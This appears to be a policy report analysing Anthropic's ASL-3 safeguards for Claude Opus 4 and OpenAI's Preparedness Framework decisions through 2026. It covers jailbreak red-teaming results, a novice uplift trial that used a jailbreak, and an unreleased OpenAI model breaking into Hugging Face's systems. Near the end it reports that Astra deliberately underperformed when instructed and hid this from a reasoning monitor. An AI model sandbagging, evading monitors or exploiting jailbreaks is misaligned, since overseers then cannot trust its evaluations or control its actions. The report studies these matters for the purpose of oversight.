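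Most measures against misuse followed the plan Anthropic had sketched in October 2024, with real-time classifiers, slower monitoring and vetted exemptions for organisations that need looser controls. Anthropic also pays people $1,500 to $26,000 for reporting a "universal" jailbreak, one that works across many weapons questions. Contractors watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login keys.

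The policy asked for protection that was "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took this to mean it must identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. It considered stricter readings, such as covering every path or stopping every attack, and rejected them as disproportionate. A company that interprets its own standard has an interest in choosing a reading it can meet, but Anthropic stated its reading and the alternatives, so others can challenge its choice.

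The two documents together answer the seven deployment criteria unevenly:

| Criterion | What Anthropic offered | What is weak or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Map of threats | summary of the threat models, drawn up with outside experts | the full threat models are internal |
| Layered defences | refusal training, classifiers, monitoring, bounties | the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons |
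| Red-teaming | two large exercises, plus tests of the release version | the large exercises used earlier classifiers |
| Rapid repair | a new classifier trained and tested in under three hours | putting it into service can take days |
| Monitoring | a list of warning signs, and an investigation and corrective action within 30 days | few numbers, and the listed responses are only examples |
| Trusted users | vetting of an organisation's legitimacy, security and record | no figures on how many are exempt |
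| Partners' systems | a short list of common measures | the full account is internal |

The red-teaming evidence is extensive, but much of it comes from earlier classifiers. In a public challenge, people tried to get eight answers about chemical weapons past an early set of classifiers. Of the 339 who got the first answer, four got all eight, taking an estimated 50 hours on average. In an earlier exercise, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that gave answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. The classifiers on Opus 4 were smaller and designed to block fewer harmless requests, and they targeted biological questions. Anthropic acknowledged that they might therefore be less robust. In an automated comparison on known attacks, the release version blocked 98.3% and an earlier system blocked 93.1%. Testers found a small number of potentially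 effective jailbreaks for the new system, and Anthropic said it had a fix for each.

A small experiment in an appendix is more direct evidence, because it measured what people could do after the classifiers had failed. Anthropic split 24 novices into three groups of eight and asked them to plan how to acquire a virus. One group had internet search, another had a model with no safeguards, and the third had a protected model and a working jailbreak from an expert. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even though it got an extra day because of technical problems. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both. This jailbreak therefore seems to have made the model much less useful. Anthropic warned against assuming the same of other jailbreaks, and the groups were too small to detect a modest effect.

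Anthropic also expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, a forecast that outsiders could in principle check. It considered this acceptable because it assumed a novice would need dozens of exchanges with the model over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that kept disappearing would be of limited use.

The uplift trial fits poorly with this assumption. Anthropic had judged the danger of Opus 4 partly by what novices could plan in two days. If a two-day plan counts as dangerous help, an attacker might get much of that help before Anthropic fixed a jailbreak. Anthropic raised this possibility, said it had no confident view of how likely it was, and provisionally left such short attacks out of its main analysis. It believed, with less confidence, that the safeguards also reduced this risk.

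### The measures against theft

Anthropic listed more than 100 new security controls. Any employee who needs the model's weights must get a second person's approval, and the permission expires. Company computers run only approved software. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, a control it called preliminary. The weights are very large files, so a strict enough limit would make copying them slow and easy to notice.

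The policy had four security criteria. For the threat model, Anthropic described six routes an attacker could take, from infected laptops to coerced employees. It listed the industry standards it followed and said that partners who host its models must have equivalent protections. It reported that 5.2% of its staff worked in security and related roles, which was barely within the range it had set and lower than a year earlier. For audits, it cited several certifications and said that outside auditors had suggested important improvements to its early design.

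The overview doesn't include the auditors' findings. Anthropic wrote that it was still working on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", but didn't say how many there were. It also didn't say how many employees could access the weights, a number that soon became important.

### The amendment of 14 May 2025

Eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the security standard, which it called a minor revision on its page of policy updates. The standard had covered theft by the company's employees, apart from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excludes all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state has compromised them. It defines them as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

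The day after the launch, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected in his *Quick takes* (2025) that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" was a bad way to run a safety policy. He pointed out that Anthropic had not explained what counts as a system that processes weights, so the exclusion could, on a broad reading, cover a large share of the technical staff. He also argued that the exclusion weakens protection against outsiders, because organised criminals often break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access.

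In the policy's changelog, Anthropic gave a reason for each threshold. For the weapons threshold, it was concerned about large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to that. Few employees could steal a model, so employees didn't change the risk much. For the AI research threshold, the main danger was a model sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't depend on theft.

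The first argument is incomplete, because one employee who steals the weights and posts them online would give large numbers of people an unprotected model. Unlike a jailbreak, this could not be fixed, since Anthropic cannot recall a stolen file. The Deployment Safeguards Report includes this scenario and calls it unlikely, partly because of the ASL-3 security measures. Greenblatt made a similar point about models spreading after a theft. He was more sympathetic to Anthropic's view on weapons than on AI research, where a stolen model could help a less careful developer move faster.

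Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic might have been out of compliance before the change, since a company that already met the old standard had little reason to lower it. He listed innocent explanations too, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep. The public record doesn't show whether his suspicion was right, because the policy required the new security only once staff could not rule out the threshold, and Anthropic has not said when the executives reached that conclusion. He did not think somewhat weaker security for Opus 4 was a grave danger in itself, and he considered other companies' security commitments worse. He mainly objected that outsiders had to take Anthropic's compliance on trust.

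### The promise to define the next safety level

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. On launch day, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, argued that the company had not done so. A company spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model was getting close to those thresholds, and that the current policy had none.

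Each side was partly right. The policy in force in May 2025 describes the abilities that would call for ASL-4, and Anthropic tested Opus 4 for them. But the policy contains neither the warning tests nor the ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic planned to add in a future update. The spokesperson also gave the wrong date. According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic dropped the promise on 31 March 2025, less than two months before the launch.

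A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether the provisional finding meant that Anthropic had technically kept its promise, since it had never concluded that Opus 4 crossed the threshold. That reading would make the promise meaningless, because Anthropic could have put off defining ASL-4 for as long as it left the finding open.

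It is fairer to say that Anthropic withdrew the promise before it fell due. It did not breach the policy in force in May, and it recorded the change, though the record was easy to miss. In its summary of the March revision on its updates page, Anthropic referred to "minor updates" and mentioned the new commitment to review all thresholds, but not the old one it replaced. Readers had to open the policy's changelog or a marked-up copy to learn that the old commitment was gone. Asked what such promises are worth, the spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had a defined process for changes, requiring board approval and consultation with the LTBT. That process makes a careless change less likely, but a company can still drop a commitment shortly before it becomes inconvenient.

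### What the determination changed

Anthropic released Opus 4 to the general public with filters, monitoring and security that no earlier Claude model had needed. It has not reported delaying the launch, and it limited the new classifiers to a narrow range of requests, so most customers would have noticed little.

Claude Opus 4 would most likely have shipped with the same safeguards even if its Capability Report had been reassuring. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had shown some improvement on weapons-related tests, Anthropic decided to protect its next top model under ASL-3 even if it had not yet found the protections necessary. It wanted them ready in time and expected to learn from running them. The policy seems to have had its effect months earlier, when managers saw a threshold coming and assigned engineers to prepare for it. This is Anthropic's own account, but the October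 2024 plans support it, since they show the company designing the same kinds of defences seven months before the launch.

The determination affected Anthropic's obligations. Once staff could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, the policy required Anthropic to apply ASL-3 and notify the US government. Anthropic's launch announcement still described ASL-3 as a precaution and said the policy allowed the company to use a higher standard than it was sure it needed. The effect was more direct for Sonnet 4, which Anthropic could sell without the extra protections once it had cleared the model.

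Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. Kaplan told TIME, in an interview that Obsolete quotes, that a user could try to make something like COVID and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

Nine months later, in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that some of its models had clearly approached the thresholds, but that it was still substantially uncertain whether they had passed them, even after long laboratory studies. Its log of policy updates, which runs to May 2026, records no final finding on Opus 4. Anthropic kept ASL-3 protections on the relevant models throughout.

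## OpenAI's Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports as the 2025 framework sets them out

OpenAI adopted Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports on 15 April 2025, five weeks before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. OpenAI says in a footnote to Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that they parallel Anthropic's reports. The names are nearly the same, but OpenAI asks for less argument in the Capabilities Report and puts an advisory group between the staff and the chief executive.

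### The version in force

Version 2 still appears to be in force. In May 2026 OpenAI published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The companion document leaves the Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports unchanged, but adds a separate Safety and Security Model Report to satisfy those laws. It also covers smaller disasters, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people, whereas the Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

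OpenAI is working on a successor to the 2025 framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), it wrote that it needed a broader approach than the current framework. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an upcoming model called Astra had shown signs of reaching the top threshold for cyberattacks. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was already rewriting the document. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on rules for safety documents that staff would need before continuing any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Version 2 ties its reports mainly to release, so these documents would be a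 new kind of report.

Meanwhile, OpenAI has kept using the old text. On 1 September it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had met the existing threshold, and in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, it still assessed models in the same categories and at the same levels. In April 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the top level, but Astra reached that level before the update.

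### Which models need a report

OpenAI applies the framework to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. Its examples include every frontier model it plans to release and any AI agent that substantially advances the state of the art, even one that only employees will use. A change to an existing model can also count, such as letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its weights. Minor updates and distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, count only if they are unexpectedly capable. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides unclear cases.

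This is broader than Anthropic's 2024 rule, which exempted models that were not "notably more capable" than the last one tested. But OpenAI expects most releases to reuse safeguards it has already tested, and it sets no expiry date for a Safeguards Report. It promises to reassess a safeguard if it finds reasonable evidence that the safeguard isn't working, whereas Anthropic had to reapprove its safeguards every year whether or not anyone had found a problem.

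Version 2 has two levels, High and Critical, in three Tracked Categories:

| Category | High | Protections at High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | security; safeguards against misuse before outside release | helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | the same, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | breaks into many well-defended critical systems through unknown flaws without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a stated goal |
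| AI self-improvement | equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | security only | does the work of a superhuman researcher, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 contains no such standard, so outsiders could not check Astra's safeguards against one written in advance.

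OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, arguing that many of the problems persuasion raises need a society-wide response and that it doesn't fit OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Even if OpenAI is right, a developer that stops measuring an ability may not notice when it becomes dangerous.

### What the SAG can conclude from a Capabilities Report

Every covered model goes through automated tests, which OpenAI calls Scalable Evaluations, before release. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report, with any observations that affect how to read them, and send it to the SAG.

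OpenAI requires nothing else in the report. Anthropic's staff had to set out threat models in their report, defend the quality of their tests and forecast how elicitation would improve. OpenAI deals with some of this separately. The SAG approves the threat models, and testers must use the model's most capable settings, the best available scaffolding and a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, but it prescribes no safety margin for capabilities that elicitation misses.

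After reading the report, the SAG can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend safeguards. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by experts, a laboratory study or a test by an outside organisation. If the automated scores stayed below the levels set for them, the SAG may conclude that the model has neither High nor Critical capability and recommend no further action.

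That last option is the biggest departure from Anthropic's procedure, under which a lack of evidence counted against the model. OpenAI's rules let the SAG clear a model because its automated scores were low, and they don't specify how to treat inconclusive evidence. A high score doesn't automatically put a model over a threshold, because the SAG makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence it has seen. OpenAI has been more careful in practice than its rules require. In the *Frontier Governance Framework* it reports having treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it.

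OpenAI chose automated tests because it now releases improved models more often, and it plans periodic deep dives to check that the tests still measure the right things. A test could become outdated between these checks. A deep dive might reveal this, but the Safety Advisory Group has to request one, and it has little reason to do so when scores are well below the threshold.

### What a Safeguards Report must show

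For a Safeguards Report, staff first list the plausible ways a release could lead to severe harm. For each one, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and the result it must achieve.

Suppose a model can help a novice make a known pathogen. One path to harm is that a novice writes prompts that get around the model's refusals. Staff might add a filter, hire red-teamers to attack it, and decide beforehand how much time and skill a successful attack should take. Another path is that a banned customer returns under a new name. A better filter wouldn't prevent that, so staff would need identity checks and a test of how many accounts a red-teamer can open without being noticed.

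The Safeguards Report should match each path to harm with its safeguards and security controls, detail how well these work, assess the remaining risk and state any notable limitations. Staff can argue that users cannot use the model's dangerous ability, that monitors will catch misuse before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or that only trustworthy people have access. The arguments can differ between paths, as long as they adequately address every plausible known path.

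The Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports replaced the 2023 framework's grades of a model before and after safeguards were applied. OpenAI now calls rerunning capability tests with the safeguards switched on "flawed". A model that refuses every question scores as harmless on these tests, even if anyone with a working jailbreak can still get the answers.

The Safety Advisory Group reads both reports and decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If it is confident that they do, it recommends release. Otherwise it can ask for more testing, or recommend stronger safeguards or different terms of release, such as limiting access to fewer users. It is supposed to keep these recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

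OpenAI's 2025 framework does not define "sufficiently". Each Safeguards Report has its own criteria for passing, and the framework does not specify how demanding they should be. Anthropic's 2024 policy was also vague, but it specified what red-teamers had to demonstrate.

### When OpenAI requires a report on misalignment

A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Version 2 has two rules about this risk, in different tables, that don't fit together well.

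In the main table, only High capability in cybersecurity requires safeguards against misalignment, and only before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI is concerned that a model that can hack and work alone for long periods could get past the monitoring and isolation the company relies on to control it.

The second table covers Research Categories, which are dangers that OpenAI doesn't yet know how to measure well or that do not cause severe harm by themselves. In this table, OpenAI calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category. But it lists the report as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It is unclear whether every such model needs the report or only those that can also work alone for long periods.

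OpenAI's usage slightly supports the narrower reading. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives both Astra's cyber capabilities and its ability to act autonomously as the reasons the framework requires safeguards for internal use. Because Astra had both, the case doesn't settle what the framework would require of OpenAI for a model that was High in biology but poor at acting autonomously.

The report might be short for such a model anyway, because one of the five kinds of argument OpenAI accepts is that the model cannot carry out the harm autonomously. The other four are that the model applies human values consistently in new situations, that it reliably follows instructions which rule out severe harm, that human and AI overseers would catch a harmful action, and that its restricted permissions leave it no way to act. Several of these are hard to establish. To test monitoring, for instance,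 OpenAI suggests that red-teamers train a hostile agent and check whether the monitors detect it. It admits that many of the techniques in its appendix need further research.

### Who decides and who can reverse a decision

As in 2023, the SAG makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the decisions. Those include whether to accept the remaining risk, and the SAG cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the SAG's members to renewable one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs.

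The SAG's members are not in a strong position to resist the chief executive, who appoints them for a year at a time. Still, Anthropic's 2024 policy had no comparable body to give its executives a formal recommendation. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decision and reasoning. Any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for sensitive information, which would give staff a way to find out if leadership overruled the group.

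The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board provides oversight. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Unlike Anthropic, however, OpenAI does not require that the board receive the report before a launch. The committee gets "visibility into processes", which could mean detailed information or very little. If the board first hears of a launch afterwards, it can reverse the decision only once customers have the model.

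The framework has a fast track for rare cases in which a risk of severe harm develops quickly, for example because OpenAI has learned something new about a model's safety. OpenAI can then ask the SAG to handle a report urgently while the SAG chair works with leadership on an immediate response. The framework sets no time limit for this. The fast track is not meant for rushed launches, and leadership would not need it for one because leadership can decide without the SAG at any time.

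OpenAI does not say which staff write either report. Under the 2023 framework, its Preparedness team ran the tests and reported on them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded that team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

OpenAI's chief executive also makes the final decision on changes to the framework. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews each proposed change and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the usual decision process. At Anthropic, the board makes the final decision on such changes.

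### If another developer takes fewer precautions

OpenAI may lower its requirements if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It reasons that such a release could raise the danger to the world so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would achieve less. It first has to confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet these conditions:

- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
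- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but a company can easily be more careful than a competitor with hardly any safeguards. Most of the protection comes from the first condition, which OpenAI assesses for itself. That condition becomes easier to meet as other dangerous models spread. If anyone can download a dangerous model, a company can argue that another adds little risk, and the next company can make the same argument and point to more models.

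The clause resembles the footnote in Anthropic's 2024 policy, except that OpenAI promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and did not promise to press the US government to act.

Other companies' models can also affect a decision when this clause is not used. When the SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it must consider, among other things, the baseline risk from models that competitors have already released. OpenAI does not commit to acknowledging this step publicly. The SAG could accept weaker safeguards because a rival's model is already available, and OpenAI could describe the outcome as an ordinary finding that the risk was low enough.

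### What OpenAI promised to publish

Some press reports in April 2025 said that OpenAI would publish both kinds of report with each launch. The framework contains no such promise. For "major deployments", a term it doesn't define, OpenAI undertakes to release information about its results. This has to include:

- the scope of the testing
- the capability evaluations for each Tracked Category
- the company's reasoning for the decision to deploy
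- any other context about the model that was decisive
- for a model beyond a High threshold, information about the safeguards

OpenAI may redact or summarise any of this information, for reasons that include protecting intellectual property. It could keep all of these commitments by publishing a good system card, without showing a Capabilities Report or a Safeguards Report to anyone outside the company.

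In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the blog post that accompanied the framework, OpenAI described Capabilities Reports as the new name for its Preparedness Scorecard. It also promised to keep publishing its "Preparedness findings with each frontier model release", as it had for earlier models such as GPT-4o. A reader could easily mistake these findings for the Capabilities Reports.

OpenAI's promise to give its reasoning for a release is useful, because the evidence alone would not show how the company weighed it. But the list of promised disclosures does not include the SAG's recommendation. If the SAG advised against a launch and the chief executive went ahead, OpenAI could publish the chief executive's reasons without mentioning the advice.

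OpenAI makes outside testing conditional too. It will work with third parties to test a model's abilities if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". The rule for testing safeguards is similar. The SAG can choose to ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence.

### How much the framework commits OpenAI to

Stein-Perlman, who had criticised Anthropic's policy six months earlier, thought Version 2 was better than its predecessor. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), he credited OpenAI with thinking more clearly about how tests and safeguards fit together, and with taking misalignment during internal use seriously. But he called the result "underspecified and totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks". His main complaint was that the sections on safeguards don't specify the level of assurance OpenAI must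 reach, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". He also worried that the cybersecurity threshold was poorly placed, which matters because the main table requires safeguards against misalignment only in that category.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the framework requires, encourages or merely allows. They pointed out that it allows the chief executive to release models with very dangerous capabilities.

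That title is slightly too strong as a description of the framework's wording. OpenAI does say it will require certain security practices for High models, including multi-factor authentication, on-call staff around the clock and regular outside audits. For misuse and misalignment, however, it gives only examples, and tells readers not to treat them as a checklist. The requirement that safeguards be sufficient is worded as mandatory, but the chief executive decides whether they are. Coggins and colleagues are right that, unless the board steps in, nothing in the text prevents a release that the SAG considers unsafe.

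OpenAI's framework leaves the choice of safeguards open. Its reasons, as far as it gives any, are that many of the techniques are immature and that different launches need different protections. That is a fair answer to anyone who wants a fixed list, and Stein-Perlman had come round to a similar view in the dispute over Anthropic's policy.

It doesn't answer his complaint about assurance, because a company can leave its choice of methods open and still say how well they must work. Anthropic did something like this for Opus 4 when it forecast how often a public jailbreak would be available. OpenAI could have required a similar figure in each Safeguards Report and promised to publish it.

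## OpenAI's determinations from o3 to the models of 2026

OpenAI's framework leaves so much to judgement that the company's decisions on particular models show how strict the framework is better than its text does. OpenAI published the first of these decisions on 16 April 2025, the day after it adopted Version 2, and found no dangerous capability. In September 2026 it released a model at the top level, Critical. The table lists the main decisions and places each release on the scale from refused release to no visible change. "Biology" means the biological and chemical category.

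| Release | OpenAI's finding | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | below High everywhere | no visible change |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High in biology, as a precaution | added safeguards |
| Open-weight gpt-oss models, August 2025 | below High, even after hostile retraining | delay, but before the finding |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | High in biology, as a precaution | added safeguards |
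| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High in cybersecurity, as a precaution | added safeguards, some abilities for vetted users only |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology | delay, narrower access, added safeguards |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, September 2026 | High in cybersecurity and biology | no visible change |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | as GPT-6 Astra, plus High in AI self-improvement | added safeguards |

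### o3 and o4-mini

o3 and o4-mini were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI (2025) wrote in their system card that its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviewed the test results and determined that neither model reached High in any category. OpenAI therefore didn't have to write a Safeguards Report, though it described some protections it had put in place anyway.

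OpenAI's determination was closest in biology. On virology questions, every model tested beat the average human score of 40%, including the older GPT-4o, so the test was no longer very useful. On questions about obscure laboratory know-how, nearly all the models beat 63%, the 80th-percentile score among PhD-level experts. None reached 80%, the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. On repairing faulty lab protocols, all the models scored below the experts' combined score of 54%, and only a version of o3 with web access and no safety training beat the median expert's score of 42%.

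OpenAI concluded that the models could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat. It also repeated an earlier warning that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, which is the High threshold. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, doubt about whether the models had reached a threshold would have counted against them.

The cybersecurity finding was easier to defend. With twelve tries at each problem, o3 solved 59% of professional-level hacking puzzles. But neither model could complete an attack on either of two simulated networks, even with hints, unless testers gave it part of the solution as code. Pattern Labs, an outside security firm, found that o3 solved none of the firm's four hard challenges and would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

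### The first High findings: ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, could browse the web, run commands on a computer and read a user's files on services such as Google Drive. It was the first model that OpenAI classified as High for biological risk, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk*. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was taking a precautionary approach.

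*ChatGPT Agent*, a post in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, found that the model performed much like earlier models such as o3, which the SAG had placed below the threshold in April. In July, OpenAI placed the new model above it. The new product gave the model more tools and wider reach, which is a reason for more caution, but the classification seems to have changed mostly because OpenAI began to place models above the threshold when the evidence was inconclusive, where in April it had left them below.

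OpenAI added safeguards because of that finding. Fortune (2025) reported that the model would refuse prompts that might be meant to help someone make a bioweapon, and that other systems would flag possibly unsafe requests for expert review. A member of OpenAI's staff said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such protections. OpenAI had set out its plans for stronger biological safeguards in June, when it saw its models approaching the threshold, so work was already under way when it made the July finding. Anthropic's experience with Claude Opus 4 in May was much the same.

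The framework also requires security controls for a High model, but OpenAI disclosed less about these. *ChatGPT Agent* criticizes OpenAI for not saying whether it claimed to have met its own security standard, and says the standard is too vague for outsiders to disprove such a claim. OpenAI also said nothing about safeguards against misalignment. The post points out that "autonomy" seemed to be the ability that triggered them and that OpenAI did not appear to measure it, a gap that caused trouble seven months later.

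In August, OpenAI also treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology, "similarly to ChatGPT agent". The precautionary finding, previously an exception for an unusual product, now covered the company's main model.

### The open-weight models of August 2025

A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer rely on filters, monitoring or account bans, and anyone can retrain the model. OpenAI had not published a language model's weights since GPT-2 in 2019. On 11 July 2025, chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that OpenAI was postponing an open-weight release planned for the following week to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He noted that nobody can withdraw weights after their release. OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August.

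Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI described the main tests in a paper published with the models. They tried to train the larger model as a capable attacker would, which they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they gave the model access to a web browser and trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking puzzles in a coding environment. The retrained model did worse than o3 in both areas. It did slightly better on some biology tests than other companies' open-weight models, but not by enough to advance the frontier much. The SAG concluded that the model did not reach High even after this training.

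This test was better than most because it measured the danger of releasing the weights, whereas testing the model as shipped would have measured its refusals. Its weakness is the comparison with o3. OpenAI classed o3 as below High, but it had just treated ChatGPT agent, which performed similarly, as High. A model somewhat weaker than o3 is therefore below the threshold by an unmeasured margin.

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. By OpenAI's count, it acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. For example, it added training data and a new test on fixing lab protocols. It declined to use best-of-N sampling on every test because it expected little gain. OpenAI listed the urgent recommendations it had turned down and gave its reasons, which gives readers a rare chance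 to dispute a company's specific decisions.

A report does not seem to have caused the delay. Altman postponed the launch to give staff time to gather more evidence, and the eventual finding was favourable. The framework may deserve some credit for the delay, since it treats publishing weights as a change that can call for a new assessment. A commercial motive is also possible. Altman had already postponed the launch once, in June, citing an unexpected research result, and on the day he announced the second delay, the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2.

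### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI again said it lacked definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out. It added monitoring and opened a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives security professionals who verify their identity access to capabilities unavailable to other users.

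The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged within days that OpenAI had violated its own framework and therefore a new California law that requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The framework's main table calls for safeguards against misalignment before a model rated High in cybersecurity is used at large scale inside the company. The group said OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place.

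OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, and it had explained this in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had not shown such autonomy on proxy tests, and the company's experts, including the SAG, agreed. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law.

The wording of the main table favors the Midas Project, because the rule there has no condition about autonomy. OpenAI's reading fits the rule's stated purpose, but OpenAI offered it in the card for the model that would otherwise have failed the test, even though AI Lab Watch had pointed out the ambiguity the previous July.

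OpenAI also treated two uncertainties differently in the same decision. It could not rule out High cyber capability, so it assumed the model had it. It also had no direct measure of long-range autonomy, only proxies, but it assumed the model lacked that capability. If it had applied the precautionary rule to both, it would have been required to have the safeguards in place, by its own interpretation.

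OpenAI did not withdraw the model or reword the framework in response to the complaint, but its practice changed. When it assessed GPT-6 Astra that summer, it applied misalignment safeguards to internal use without any dispute about whether they were required.

### GPT-6 Astra: the first Critical finding

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including in training. It confirmed the finding on 1 September and released the model two days later.

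The strongest evidence came from two long trials in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but could not steer it. In the first, Astra broke out of a widely used browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that the browser build used in the trial lacked some of the usual defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In the second, Astra took over a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

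Other evidence was more mixed. Irregular, an outside security lab, gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and one browser and one operating system are not obviously many. OpenAI could have argued for a lower grade, and it deserves credit for not doing so, since a Critical finding placed real burdens on the company.

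The biology finding shows how much a scoring rule can matter. On the know-how questions where o3 had fallen short, Astra answered 63% correctly, well below the 80% mark. But it refused many questions, and OpenAI counts refusals as correct to avoid underestimating a model, which raised the score to 90%. Astra passed three of the four marks for High and none of the four for Critical.

Low scores are less trustworthy than they were in 2025. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on purpose in a quiz on dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". There is no sign that it did try, but the findings that Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in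 AI self-improvement both rest on scores that fell below a threshold.

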